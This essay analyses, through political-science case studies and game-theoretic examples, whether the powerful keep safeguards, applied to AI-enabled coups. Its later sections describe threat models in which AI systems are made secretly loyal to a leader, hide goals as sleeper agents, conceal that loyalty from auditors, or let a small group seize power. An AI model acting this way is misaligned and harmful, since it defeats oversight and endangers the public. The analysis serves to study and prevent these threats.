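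Popova's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies* tests whether rulers who expect to lose office build protections. It compares Russia and Ukraine, which had inherited similar Soviet legal systems and then diverged politically. Around 2000, Popova writes, Ukrainian incumbents had a realistic chance of losing the next election, while Russian incumbents were almost certain to win. Yet the Ukrainians politicised many more cases and persistently pressured judges.

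Popova's *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* uses four datasets, which together contain about 1,000 court decisions from 1998 to 2004. Some of these cases concerned who could run for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and in Russia in 2003. If judges were independent, a candidate's closeness to the government should not have affected the ruling. According to *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, courts were less independent by this test in Ukraine, the more politically competitive country.

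*The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts* uses defamation suits as another test. Courts in both countries were politicised, though more so in one than in the other. In Russia, for example, a Moscow court in February 2002 ordered the opposition newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* to pay $1 million to a judge whose lavish lifestyle it had reported on. Within a week, the paper also owed $500,000 to a bank it had linked to money laundering. Together, the two awards exceeded its annual turnover.

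Popova's findings seriously challenge the insurance theory because they are based on actual rulings, while most other studies rely on general ratings. But a government that wins elections easily may have few cases it needs to win, and a court can look independent simply because nobody has asked it for a favorable ruling. The Russian courts' better record does not show that they would have refused such a request.

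In December 2004, Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled a rigged presidential run-off that the government's candidate had supposedly won, and ordered a new vote. *Judges and Politicians* mentions a theory that would explain this ruling, which is that judges resist pressure when they expect a change of government because they will soon have to work under the other side. Political competition may therefore lead politicians to press judges harder while also giving judges a reason to disobey.

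In *Putin-Style “Rule of Law” & the Prospects for Change*, Popova extends her argument to Russia's future. She expects that if Putin's regime weakens, it will use the courts more against dissidents and against rivals within the ruling coalition. Under the insurance theory, at least some of those insiders would start to want fair trials.

### Why fear can lead to either response

The political risk of interfering with courts could explain much of the disagreement. Aydın argues that voters can deter a government from pressuring judges only if they find out about the pressure, trust the courts enough to mind, and are able and willing to punish the government. A close election makes a government more afraid of voters in a country with a free press and well-established parties, but where the government controls the media and people are used to judges taking orders, it just makes a friendly judge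 more useful.

Governments can misjudge how the public will react to interference with the courts. In 2004, after an attempt to impeach him, Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and replaced them with allies. The new court then dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, riots broke out, and Congress removed Gutiérrez from office. Aydın uses the episode to show that Gutiérrez did not take the public seriously as a threat, although he should have.

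A court can also help the government before the election. An established party can survive losing a lawsuit, but many parties in newer democracies exist mainly to get their leader elected, so a court can destroy one by barring its leader from the ballot. A government facing such parties therefore gains much more from a single obedient judge than one facing established parties does.

A ruler who might go to prison after losing office has more reason to want a fair trial, but also more reason to avoid losing. In the worked example, a breach was worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing power from 20% to about 10% per period. If an unrestrained opponent would leave the weaker party with a payoff of −11 instead of −4, the breach is worthwhile only if it cuts that chance to about 4%. A worse fate therefore makes partly successful entrenchment less attractive, but a ruler who can become almost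 completely safe may still choose it.

That calculation assumes that the other side would show the same restraint, and a ruler who doubts this has much less reason to hold back. Carlos Menem, president of Argentina from 1989 to 1999, governed when nobody expected such restraint. According to Aydın, when Menem was asked why he was not trying to strengthen the judiciary, he asked why he should be the only president in fifty years "who hasn't had his own court".

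One tentative way to reconcile these studies is that rulers who fear defeat should protect the courts as insurance when interfering with them would hurt the government, when obedient judges cannot decide elections, and when each side has some reason to trust the other with the courts. Nobody has tested all of these conditions together. They also make the theory hard to disprove, because someone could adjust them afterwards to explain almost any result.

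### An American law with an expiry date

In individual cases, rulers who feared defeat often built protections narrower than a right for everyone. In July 1798, the Federalist majority in the US Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president. The law did not protect the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. Prosecutors used it against opposition editors and Congressman Matthew Lyon, who went to jail.

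The Sedition Act's last section kept it in force until March 3, 1801, when President John Adams's term was about to end. His party could renew the law if he won again, but his successor would not inherit it if he lost. Jefferson won the 1800 election, the Act expired, and he pardoned the people convicted under it.

The Sedition Act's expiry date looks like insurance against losing office, although there are other explanations. An expiry date can win over hesitant legislators, and Congress may have wanted a temporary measure because it passed the Act during an undeclared naval war with France. A companion law, the Alien Friends Act, lasted two years, a period not tied to the end of Adams's term. If the Federalists did want insurance, they limited what their successors could do to them without limiting their own power while Adams was president. A government could do the same with an AI surveillance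 power that expires on inauguration day.

### Mexico in 1994 and 2024

Mexico fits the theory more closely. By 1994, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had held the presidency for 65 years, but its dominance was weakening. That year, President Ernesto Zedillo expanded the Supreme Court's power to review laws. The political scientist Jodi Finkel, whose work Aydın cites, attributes the reform to the PRI's fear of losing power. The reform let a third of the members of a legislative chamber challenge a new law before the court, a power that is useful to a large party in opposition. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

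Thirty years later, the ruling party, Morena, was much stronger. It won the presidency in June 2024 with about 60% of the vote, and its coalition won a two-thirds majority in the lower house and came close to one in the Senate. In September it changed the constitution so that voters would elect judges throughout the federal judiciary, including the Supreme Court. Sitting judges had to run for election or leave, and a new tribunal gained the power to discipline them. Only about 13% of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025.

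The PRI strengthened Mexico's Supreme Court in 1994 as its own power was weakening, and Morena weakened the court in 2024 when it was dominant, as the insurance theory would predict. However, the 1994 reform also removed all the sitting justices and let Zedillo nominate their replacements, so it was partly a way for the PRI to choose the judges who would protect it later. The two parties also differed in other ways. The PRI needed other parties' votes to amend the constitution, while Morena's coalition had nearly enough votes of its own, and the court had blocked several of Morena's main laws. The difference between 1994 and 2024 could therefore reflect how much the court was obstructing the government, or whether the government had the votes to change the court, as well as how secure it felt in office.

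The 2024 overhaul also fits poorly with Popova's theory, if one takes the theory to mean that strong governments leave courts alone. A government secure in power may not need to pressure judges in individual cases, but it may still remove a court that obstructs its programme.

### Hungary before and after a feared defeat

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and did not expect to lose office soon. It wrote a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court and lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced many senior judges out at once. A judicial reorganisation also cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka.

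By 2025 Fidesz had more reason to worry, because it trailed a new opposition party, Tisza, in many polls ahead of the April 2026 election. In 2025 parliament made Péter Polt, chief prosecutor for most of Orbán's time in power, president of the Constitutional Court and gave his successor as prosecutor a nine-year term. Critics had long accused Polt of protecting the government's allies from investigation.

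If these appointments were insurance, they protected Fidesz by putting people it trusted in important posts, and did nothing to make the posts more independent. Electing a new constitutional judge or chief prosecutor takes two-thirds of parliament, so a new government with a smaller majority would struggle to replace Fidesz's appointees. One with two-thirds could amend the constitution and cut their terms short, as Fidesz had done to Baka. Long terms therefore protect a losing party best after a narrow defeat, since after a heavy one it depends on its opponents choosing not to cut terms short as it did.

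### How much courts can tell us about AI rules

Even the evidence on courts relies on uncertain measurements, because nobody can observe judicial independence directly. Aydın used one expert survey and warned that the results could be biased if the experts' views reflected other things about a country. Davis, and Epperly and Zeng, used an index that combines eight existing indicators. Combining them reduces random error, but several draw on the same US State Department human rights reports, so they may share the same errors. Counting rulings against the government is also an imperfect measure, since a government sometimes welcomes a defeat that lets it drop an unpopular policy.

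Political competition is also not randomly assigned to countries. A court that protects opposition parties can make elections closer, so judicial independence may increase competition as well as result from it. Aydın acknowledges that the study cannot rule this out. Comparing a country with itself over time is better than comparing different countries, but a corruption scandal or financial crisis can still weaken a government and embolden its judges in the same year.

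AI rules also differ from courts in ways that affect the result. Judges have their own careers and reputations and can start to resist a government they think is about to fall, which a loyal AI agent would have no reason to do. Changing a model's training can also be much less visible than dismissing 27 judges, so it might never provoke the kind of public anger that removed Gutiérrez.

Written guarantees seem to be especially weak evidence of protection. In Aydın's data, constitutional provisions on judicial independence, judicial review and judges' salaries did not significantly predict how independent the courts actually were. Clear text alone is not a good reason to assume that a model specification does better.

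AI limits might be sturdier than courts in one respect. The pressure that Popova describes works case by case, often on a local judge whom a politician can threaten or reward, and a minister can't threaten or reward an AI agent in that way. But one change to the agent's training could alter every copy at once, whereas a government that wants obedient courts usually has to win over many judges.

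## How does advanced AI change the odds of losing power?

Rulers in these cases could lose power partly because they depended on people who might stop cooperating. Gutiérrez lost office when members of Congress turned against him, and the Ukrainian government could not make the Supreme Court accept a rigged vote. The insurance motive weakens as the danger of losing power falls, so anything that lets a ruler govern with fewer people reduces the ruler's reason to protect those who lose power.

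In their April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect advanced AI to have this effect. They mean systems that outperform top human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyber offence, together with robots that can do a soldier's work. These would be far more capable than anything available when they wrote, and they acknowledge wide disagreement about when or whether such systems will arrive. If the systems arrive by 2030, they estimate that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies.

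### Fewer people to persuade

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to obey. AI systems could do all of these jobs while taking orders from one person. In Forethought's military scenario, a country that fears a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order, even though nobody planned a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect blind loyalty by default, because they think many people will press for AI that obeys the law, especially in armies. But they worry that leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems and may get their way.

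A leader with an AI army that is openly loyal to him still needs judges, legislators and voters to tolerate it, but they can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. The head of an AI company who has replaced its engineers with AI systems could have those systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. The company might eventually sell such systems to an army that believed they followed the law. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but it is much less clear that such a model would pass the checks an army should run before giving it weapons.

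The third danger is that a few people keep the strongest systems for themselves. They could then manage without the planners, engineers and lawyers that a large project normally needs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and large workforces are hard to keep quiet or recruit for something most people would find abhorrent. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since a leader could use the best AI advice to work out which systems would stay loyal, or to hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

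A plot is more likely to fail if it needs more accomplices. Suppose that it fails if anyone refuses, and that each person independently has a 90% chance of going along. The chance that all of them cooperate is 73% with three accomplices and 35% with ten. A million copies of one AI system are closer to one accomplice than to a million, because they share the same training and will mostly make the same choice. This uniformity can also help the defenders. If the developers have trained the system to refuse, every copy refuses, and the plotter can't replace it with a more compliant copy as he might replace an officer.

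### How good the odds must be

We can use the payoffs from the earlier two-party example to ask when a party in power should gamble on ruling forever. Under restraint, the party in power gets 7 per period and the other gets 3. Without restraint, the party in power gets 10 and the other gets −4. In both cases, each period of waiting multiplies a payoff by 0.9. Suppose that from the next period on, each party has an even chance of holding power.

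If restraint continues, the party in power gets 7 now and an average of 5 in each later period, which is worth 7 + 45 = 52. Permanent unrestrained rule is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100. After a failed seizure, the other side rules permanently and shows no restraint, which is worth −4 / 0.1 = −40. If q is the chance of success, an attempt pays when

100q − 40(1 − q) > 52,

so q has to be above 92 / 140, or about 66%. A plotter with the 90% accomplices above could afford three of them, but four would be slightly too many.

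When losing an ordinary election is less painful, an attempt to seize power needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile. If restrained rule gives the party out of power 5 rather than 3, continued restraint is worth 61 and an attempt needs a 72% chance of success. That assumes the party in power gives up nothing to provide the extra 2. If the extra 2 came out of its share, so that both sides always got 5, continued restraint would be worth only 50 and the required chance would be 64%, slightly lower than when the loser got 3. So better treatment of losers discourages a seizure only if the winner gives up clearly less than the loser gains.

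Other changes to the example have larger effects:

| Change to the example | An attempt pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| The party out of power gets 5 under restraint | 72% |
| The new ruler faces a 2% chance of overthrow in each later period | 78% |
| Half of all failed attempts go unnoticed | 49% |
| If the party waits, a rival has an even chance of seizing power for good | 33% |

In the third row, an overthrown ruler gets −4 for ever. If the chance of overthrow is above about 6% per period, seizing power is not worth attempting even if it is certain to succeed at first. So in this example, much of the deterrent is the difficulty of staying in power, which AI might also reduce. 80,000 Hours notes that a government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union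 fell partly because they had rivals, which a single world power would not have.

Hidden loyalties matter most in the fourth row. A general who orders tanks into the capital and fails will probably go to prison, but someone whose secretly loyal AI never gets the chance to act may carry on as before, at 52 rather than −40, and can try again later.

The numbers are invented, so 66% is not an estimate of the odds any real leader would require. The calculation assumes that the party knows its odds, has no scruples, does not mind risk and gets only one try. A cautious leader would require better odds, and an overconfident one might go ahead with much worse ones. The calculation also values permanent rule at 10 per period, the same as an unrestrained party gets today. If AI raised that value to 20 and changed nothing else, the required odds would fall to 38%, but an AI boom that multiplied every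 payoff equally would not change them.

The best reason to doubt that AI makes seizing power attractive is that the AI might not hand the power over. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason power may stay distributed, since people will be less willing to stage a coup with an AI system if they suspect it does not reliably pursue its user's goals. A plotter who removes the humans involved also loses anyone who could notice that the AI is pursuing goals of its own. This deterrent would weaken as developers got better at making AI follow instructions, which could make a human seizure of power more tempting unless they also limited what the AI would agree to do.

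### Would powerful leaders want safeguards?

In its report, Forethought argues that behind a veil of ignorance, even the most powerful leaders would want firm protections against AI-enabled coups. These include rules for how AI systems behave, checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems with several independent bodies.

The example supports this, at least for leaders who don't know who would win. Suppose ten equally placed leaders face a scramble in which one will rule permanently and the other nine will get −4 in each period. Each leader's expected payoff is 10 − 36 = −26. If they instead took turns at random under restraint, each would hold power a tenth of the time and have an expected payoff of 34. Each leader's expected payoff from the scramble falls as the number of contenders rises.

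But real leaders know something about where they stand. The head of a project well ahead of all others has much less reason to accept the bargain than someone who might be first or fifth. This is probably why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want a broad consensus "today", after which powerful actors could keep one another in check.

A leader may also agree that AI coups are a danger and conclude that trusted allies should be in charge of the AI. Some safeguards make it easier to put them there. For example, 80,000 Hours says that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Leaders who all want to prevent coups may therefore support different safeguards.

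### Why people might fail to stop it

Hadshar co-wrote the coup report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, but she doubts that shared interests will be enough. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful now. Hadshar replied that present checks and balances evolved over centuries to deal with human speeds and abilities. Very rapid AI progress might be over before courts or legislatures could respond. In the two-party game, this would mean there were no later rounds in which to punish a breach.

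Confusion could have the same effect more slowly. Hadshar expects that, by default, outsiders will find it hard to learn who has the best models and the most computing power, and what private deals the main players have made. They may not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a change that would shut them out for good. People who lose control gradually also have no single event to resist, such as a cancelled election.

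Other problems may also absorb people's attention. In a summary of the interview, Qureshi lists war, unemployment and the question of whether AI systems are sentient. Hadshar compares the situation with existential risk, which elites are divided on even though it threatens them as much as anyone. She accepts that powerful people would fight hard if they saw clearly what was happening and had nothing more urgent to deal with.

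Some of them might take money instead. In the example, a party out of power that expects restraint to continue has a position worth 48, so an offer of 5 per period for ever, worth 50, would be enough to buy its consent. But the buyer may stop paying. Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could replace even the closest allies with AI systems, and would then have little reason to honour old bargains. Hadshar mentions that AI might one day enforce agreements permanently, which would make promises of restraint more believable as well as bribes.

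Hadshar also told 80,000 Hours that some companies are trying to reach human-level AI first, and that the US openly seeks dominance in AI, even though this may encourage others to race. Warnings about concentration of power could make matters worse. 80,000 Hours cautions that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to seize power, some may try to do so first. In the last row of the table, fear of a rival halves the odds of success that a party needs, which shows how strong this temptation could be.

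80,000 Hours grants that voters, journalists and civil society will try to keep the power they have, and that existing institutions may be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent misuse of AI workforces. I think the most serious objection is that people may be confused about what is going on, because the other objections matter less if people understand it.

### How far ahead is the leader?

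Whether anyone could gain exclusive access to much stronger AI depends partly on how close the competitors are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since another model overtook it in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

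These are changes in which model leads, so they overstate how often one company overtakes another. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) begins with two from OpenAI, then one from Google DeepMind, then two more from OpenAI. Across those five models, the lead passed to a new model four times but to a different company only twice.

The best models that anyone can download and run are also well under a year behind the best closed models. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two averages are a little hard to reconcile, because the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

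The economist Brad DeLong takes a similar trend as evidence against runaway leads. His *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* discusses a chart in which the top model's lead over the rest shrank from 26% to 6%. If that is the right measure, he writes, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" business. The percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, so a 6% higher score does not mean 6% more ability. But frequent changes at the top make it hard to argue that any company already has a lead its competitors can't close.

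One company could be well ahead even if the companies' released models are about equally capable. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released, and public rankings cannot show how far ahead those are. Competition between equally capable companies would also not prevent every kind of power seizure. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal even if several equally good companies were competing to supply it. In that case, the government's own checks would have failed, and so would the companies' ability to agree on what they would refuse to sell. The executives of several evenly matched companies could also hold too much power as a group.

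### Could a small lead grow?

A four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI improved ten times as quickly, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Progress could speed up this much if AI systems did enough of the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such progress could keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

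- the improvement in algorithms for a given increase in research effort;
- the increase in research effort from more capable AI;
- the increase in capability from better algorithms.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first quantity is 1. They estimate the third at about 6.5 from past data on computing power and Epoch's index. More capable AI must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index.

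Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gain is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower still. On these numbers, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although they believe the feedback is getting stronger.

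The margin could disappear if algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold annual growth, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. At that rate, if research effort still only triples, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation helps organise the question, but it can't settle whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

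Forecasts are similarly uncertain. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would not guarantee that growth tripled. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, progress could slow down even if AI did all the research, if new ideas became harder to find or experiments needed more computing power than anyone could supply.

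They also think acceleration is more likely at first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A company could then pull far ahead in software without becoming much better at politics or running an army. That would make some routes to power easier than others, and sceptics therefore have a reason to doubt that a lead in AI research would quickly become a lead in everything.

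Even when AI progress strongly feeds further progress, it need not favour one company. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares how much further improvement each gain produces with how quickly research gets harder. The resulting number works like an epidemic's reproduction number, with gains multiplying above 1 and dying away below it. Burtsev shows that when improvements spread between organisations, the number can be above 1 for the whole field while being below 1 for every organisation on its own.

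Suppose that a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.5 at its rival. These further gains total 1.2, so progress across the two companies speeds up, but a lead of 1 shrinks to 0.2. If the leader stops its discoveries from reaching the rival, its gain of 1 leads only to a further 0.7 and then fades, because nothing comes back from the rival's work. On this model, a company can pull away by keeping secrets only if a gain of 1 in its own research already leads to a further gain of more than 1 at that company.

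A company that reached that point might not stay there. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can end as research gets harder, and the time needed to build each new system limits how fast gains can multiply. Competitors might then catch up, but even a temporary lead could do lasting political damage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give political elites a brief surge of power, which they might use to capture institutions. A leader who used that time to install loyal AI systems throughout the army could keep control of the army long after rival companies had caught up.

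## Does mutual restraint require rough equality of power?

Several philosophers have argued that the powerful restrain themselves only when they have reason to fear those they have power over. A ruler whose soldiers cannot refuse orders has little to fear from the people. These philosophers hold that once one side is far stronger, the other may hope for kindness but has no protection it can count on. If they are right, a wide enough lead in AI would end mutual restraint, no matter how patient the leader was.

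### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Thomas Hobbes began his case for government from the claim that people are roughly equal. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he observes that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mental ability than in strength (*Excerpts from Leviathan*). Since nobody is safe, everybody has a reason to give up the freedom to attack, provided the others do too.

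Later in the book, Hobbes considers someone whose power nobody could resist. That person would have had no reason to give up anything and could have ruled everyone as he chose. Hobbes was thinking of God, because every human ruler has to sleep and to rely on armed guards. Constant surveillance and automated guards could bring a human ruler closer to having such power.

David Hume imagined creatures that lived among us and could reason, but were too weak to resist us or to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only while we allowed it. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and describes its condition for justice as a rough equality of power. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* specifies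 that this equality is the ability to make others feel one's resentment. A party that can do enough damage can therefore meet Hume's condition even if it is smaller, poorer or less clever than its neighbour.

Hume also wrote that Europeans' superiority tempted them to imagine that they stood in this position toward American Indians, and that they threw off the restraints of justice and even those of humanity, which should still have bound them. The word "imagine" matters because a power holder that overestimates its lead may behave as badly as one that really has it.

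Hume thought that no individual could gain such power over a whole population by himself. In his essay on the original contract (in *Excerpts from David Hume's Essays*), he argues that one man's limbs and courage could never subject multitudes. Fleets and armies can, but their force comes from authority, which other people have to accept. An army of loyal machines would be the first large force that did not depend on that acceptance.

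Hume's claim is about what the strong owe the weak, not whether they will keep AI safeguards. The two questions have the same answer only if self-interest is the sole motive for restraint.

### What a bargain between unequals is worth

The philosopher David Gauthier turned this tradition into a theory of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that rational people accept limits on themselves because everyone does better under those limits than in conflict. Each person measures their concession by comparing what a deal gives them with the most they could have hoped for, and the fairest deal makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible.

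Suppose two equally strong parties have 10 to divide. Fighting would destroy 4 and leave each with 3. Either could hope for at most 7, since the other would refuse anything below 3. Under Gauthier's rule each gets 5, so each gives up half of the 4 it could have gained over fighting.

If one party grows stronger, so that a fight would give it 7 and its rival 1, only 2 remains to bargain over. The same rule then gives the stronger party 8 and the weaker one 2. If the stronger party could take all 10 without loss, there would be nothing to bargain over. In this example, whatever the weaker party gets beyond what it could hold by force comes entirely from the destruction that an agreement avoids. A technology that allowed conquest with little expense or destruction would reduce that extra amount, even if it didn't change which party was stronger.

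Gauthier accepts much of this. He writes that only beings who are roughly equal in ability, or whose abilities complement each other, can expect cooperation to benefit them all. A weaker party that is useful to the stronger one may meet the second condition. Where neither condition holds, one party may do best by coercing the other, and his theory gives it no reason to stop.

He does try to limit the advantage of force with a rule adapted from John Locke, under which nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. He argues that people forced into a deal have no reason to honour it once the force is gone. This is a good warning to a master who plans to free his slaves and still expects them to work for him, but it matters less to one who can easily go on using force.

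In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan asked what happens to an agreement as the parties' strength changes. He has people begin in anarchy, where they waste effort stealing and guarding what they have, so they agree to disarm and recognise one another's property. The terms depend on what each could have held in anarchy. If the differences between people are large, Buchanan says, the agreement may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than they need to survive.

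The parties' strength keeps changing after they agree, but their rights do not change with it. In the example, Buchanan expects the party that agreed to 5 when a fight was worth 3 to demand new terms once a fight is worth 7. He thinks rights are stable only when they stay close to what a fresh negotiation would produce. This means that a safeguard against misuse of AI depends less on when it was agreed than on what the leading party could get by walking away from it today.

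### A junta of three

Two-party bargains leave out the possibility that weaker parties will combine, which Hobbes considered half of the reason people are equal. The economist Gordon Tullock nevertheless predicted that a junta would shrink to one man, as plotters either removed their colleagues or failed and lost their own places. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote this prediction but find, in a model of the same process, that the shrinking can stop much earlier.

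*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) models a ruling group in which each member has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel the rest. Members want to stay in the group and share power with as few others as possible, and they cannot make binding promises.

Suppose three members have strengths 3, 4 and 5, and each would rather rule alone. Any two of them hold more than half of the total strength of 12, so they can expel the third. But if 3 and 4 expel 5, then 4 has more than half of the remaining 7 and expels 3. The member with strength 3 can foresee this and refuses to take part. For the same reason, neither 3 nor 4 will join 5 in a plot, so all three stay.

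If the strongest member has 8 instead of 5, it has more than half of the total of 15 and expels the other two without needing a partner. This matches the paper's general result that groups of three usually last under majority rule unless one member is disproportionately powerful. With partners of 3 and 4, the dividing line is 7, their combined power. Restraint here therefore requires only a loose equality. A member with 6.9 is more than twice as strong as the weakest and still can't expel anyone.

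Other combinations give less intuitive results:

| Strengths | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 alone |
| 4, 4, 5 | The two 4s |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 0.1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |

Exact equality between two members is bad for the third. Two members with 4 each can safely expel the one with 5, since neither could then expel the other. In the fourth row, the other three expel the strongest member, because together they have 12 of the 22 and can trust one another afterwards. Being well ahead is therefore dangerous until the leader outweighs everyone else combined, and a leader who knows this may hurry to reach that point.

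The last row matters most for ordinary people. A member with almost no strength is eliminated at once because the other three form a stable group without it. Their restraint toward one another does not protect it. A balance among several AI companies or governments could likewise keep each of them from crushing the others while they all ignored everyone else.

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength and that strength never changes. If all three members expected the member with 5 to have 8 next year, the original balance would already be at risk. The member with 4 could save itself only by expelling the member with 5 now. The member with 3 would lose its place whether it helped or not, so fear of the member with 4 would no longer stop it from helping.

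### Equality at one moment or over time

A party that has just lost an election may fail Hume's test, but under the insurance argument, its chance of governing later protects it. The parties need to be roughly equal over a long period, but one can be much weaker at any given moment.

In the earlier two-party example, mutual restraint means that a party gives up 3 in each period in power and avoids losing 7 in each period out of power. If one party wins more often and both are extremely patient, the stronger party gains from restraint as long as it governs no more than 70% of the time. At 70%, over 100 periods, it gives up 3 × 70 = 210 and avoids losing 7 × 30 = 210. With the discount factor of 0.9 used before, the limit is lower. If the rival has a 20% chance of losing power in each period in office, the stronger party's own chance must be at least about 13%, which means it governs at most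 about 60% of the time.

The ceiling rises with the harm that the protection prevents. If the party out of power would lose 14 rather than 7 from abuse, an extremely patient party could govern up to 82% of the time and still prefer restraint. Protections against the worst abuses, such as imprisonment without trial, should therefore survive greater inequality of power than protections against minor ones.

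### The Edict of Nantes

French history provides a long test of whether rights depend on the power to retaliate. In April 1598, after more than three decades of religious war, Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes. It gave the Huguenots, France's Protestant minority, freedom of conscience, public worship in certain places, access to public office, and special courts with judges of both faiths. Separate royal warrants let them keep garrisons in towns they already held, partly at the crown's expense. The warrants ran for eight years, and the crown later extended them.

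In the 1620s, Louis XIII fought a series of Huguenot revolts. La Rochelle, their most important stronghold, surrendered in October 1628 after a siege of more than a year. The Peace of Alès took away the Huguenots' remaining strongholds in June 1629 but left the Edict's religious and civil rights in force. Louis XIV revoked those rights in October 1685. He gave pastors two weeks to convert or leave the country and forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, though perhaps 200,000 did.

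The Huguenots lost their strongholds before they lost their rights, which fits the theory. The Catholic majority never expected to live under a Protestant government, so it had no insurance motive. It had only another civil war to fear, and after 1629 the Huguenots could hardly fight one.

The 56 years between the loss of the strongholds and the loss of the rights fit less well. One explanation is that the crown had other problems. It was at war with Spain until 1659, often with Protestant allies, and it faced a revolt of nobles and judges between 1648 and 1653 in which most Huguenots stayed loyal. The government confirmed the Edict in 1652, while it still needed that loyalty. From the 1660s, officials read the Edict as narrowly as they could and demolished churches that it did not clearly allow. In 1681 they began lodging soldiers in Protestant homes to force conversions. On this reading,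 losing the strongholds made the rights easy to remove, and the crown removed them when it had the time and the wish. This explanation's weakness is that it would also have fitted a revocation in 1640 or 1720.

The strongholds also gave Louis XIII one of his reasons for attacking the Huguenots, because a minority with its own garrisons looked to the crown like a rival state. When a weaker party arms itself to deter abuse, it can provoke the stronger one to attack.

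Protestants regained some rights a century later without any change in the balance of force, which counts against the theory. In 1787 Louis XVI allowed them to marry legally and gave them a recognised civil status, although they had no strongholds and no prospect of getting any. Writers and officials had campaigned for decades against their treatment, and by then many educated Catholics found it shameful. The 1787 edict gave Protestants much less than the one of 1598 and did not allow public worship.

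### Truces and principles

John Rawls used the religious conflicts of this period to distinguish two kinds of peace. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he notes that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Each side would therefore tolerate the other only while it could not win. Rawls calls this a *modus vivendi*, in effect a truce. He contrasts it with an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different beliefs support the same rules for their own moral reasons. The test is whether a side would keep the rules after it became dominant.

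France failed that test after 1629, but Rawls thought a truce could become more than a truce. He describes how people may first accept a constitution reluctantly, then come to value what it does for them, and gradually adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Rough equality of power might then be necessary only at the start. The Edict shows that this change can take more than two generations, if it happens at all, and AI capabilities may shift the balance of power much sooner.

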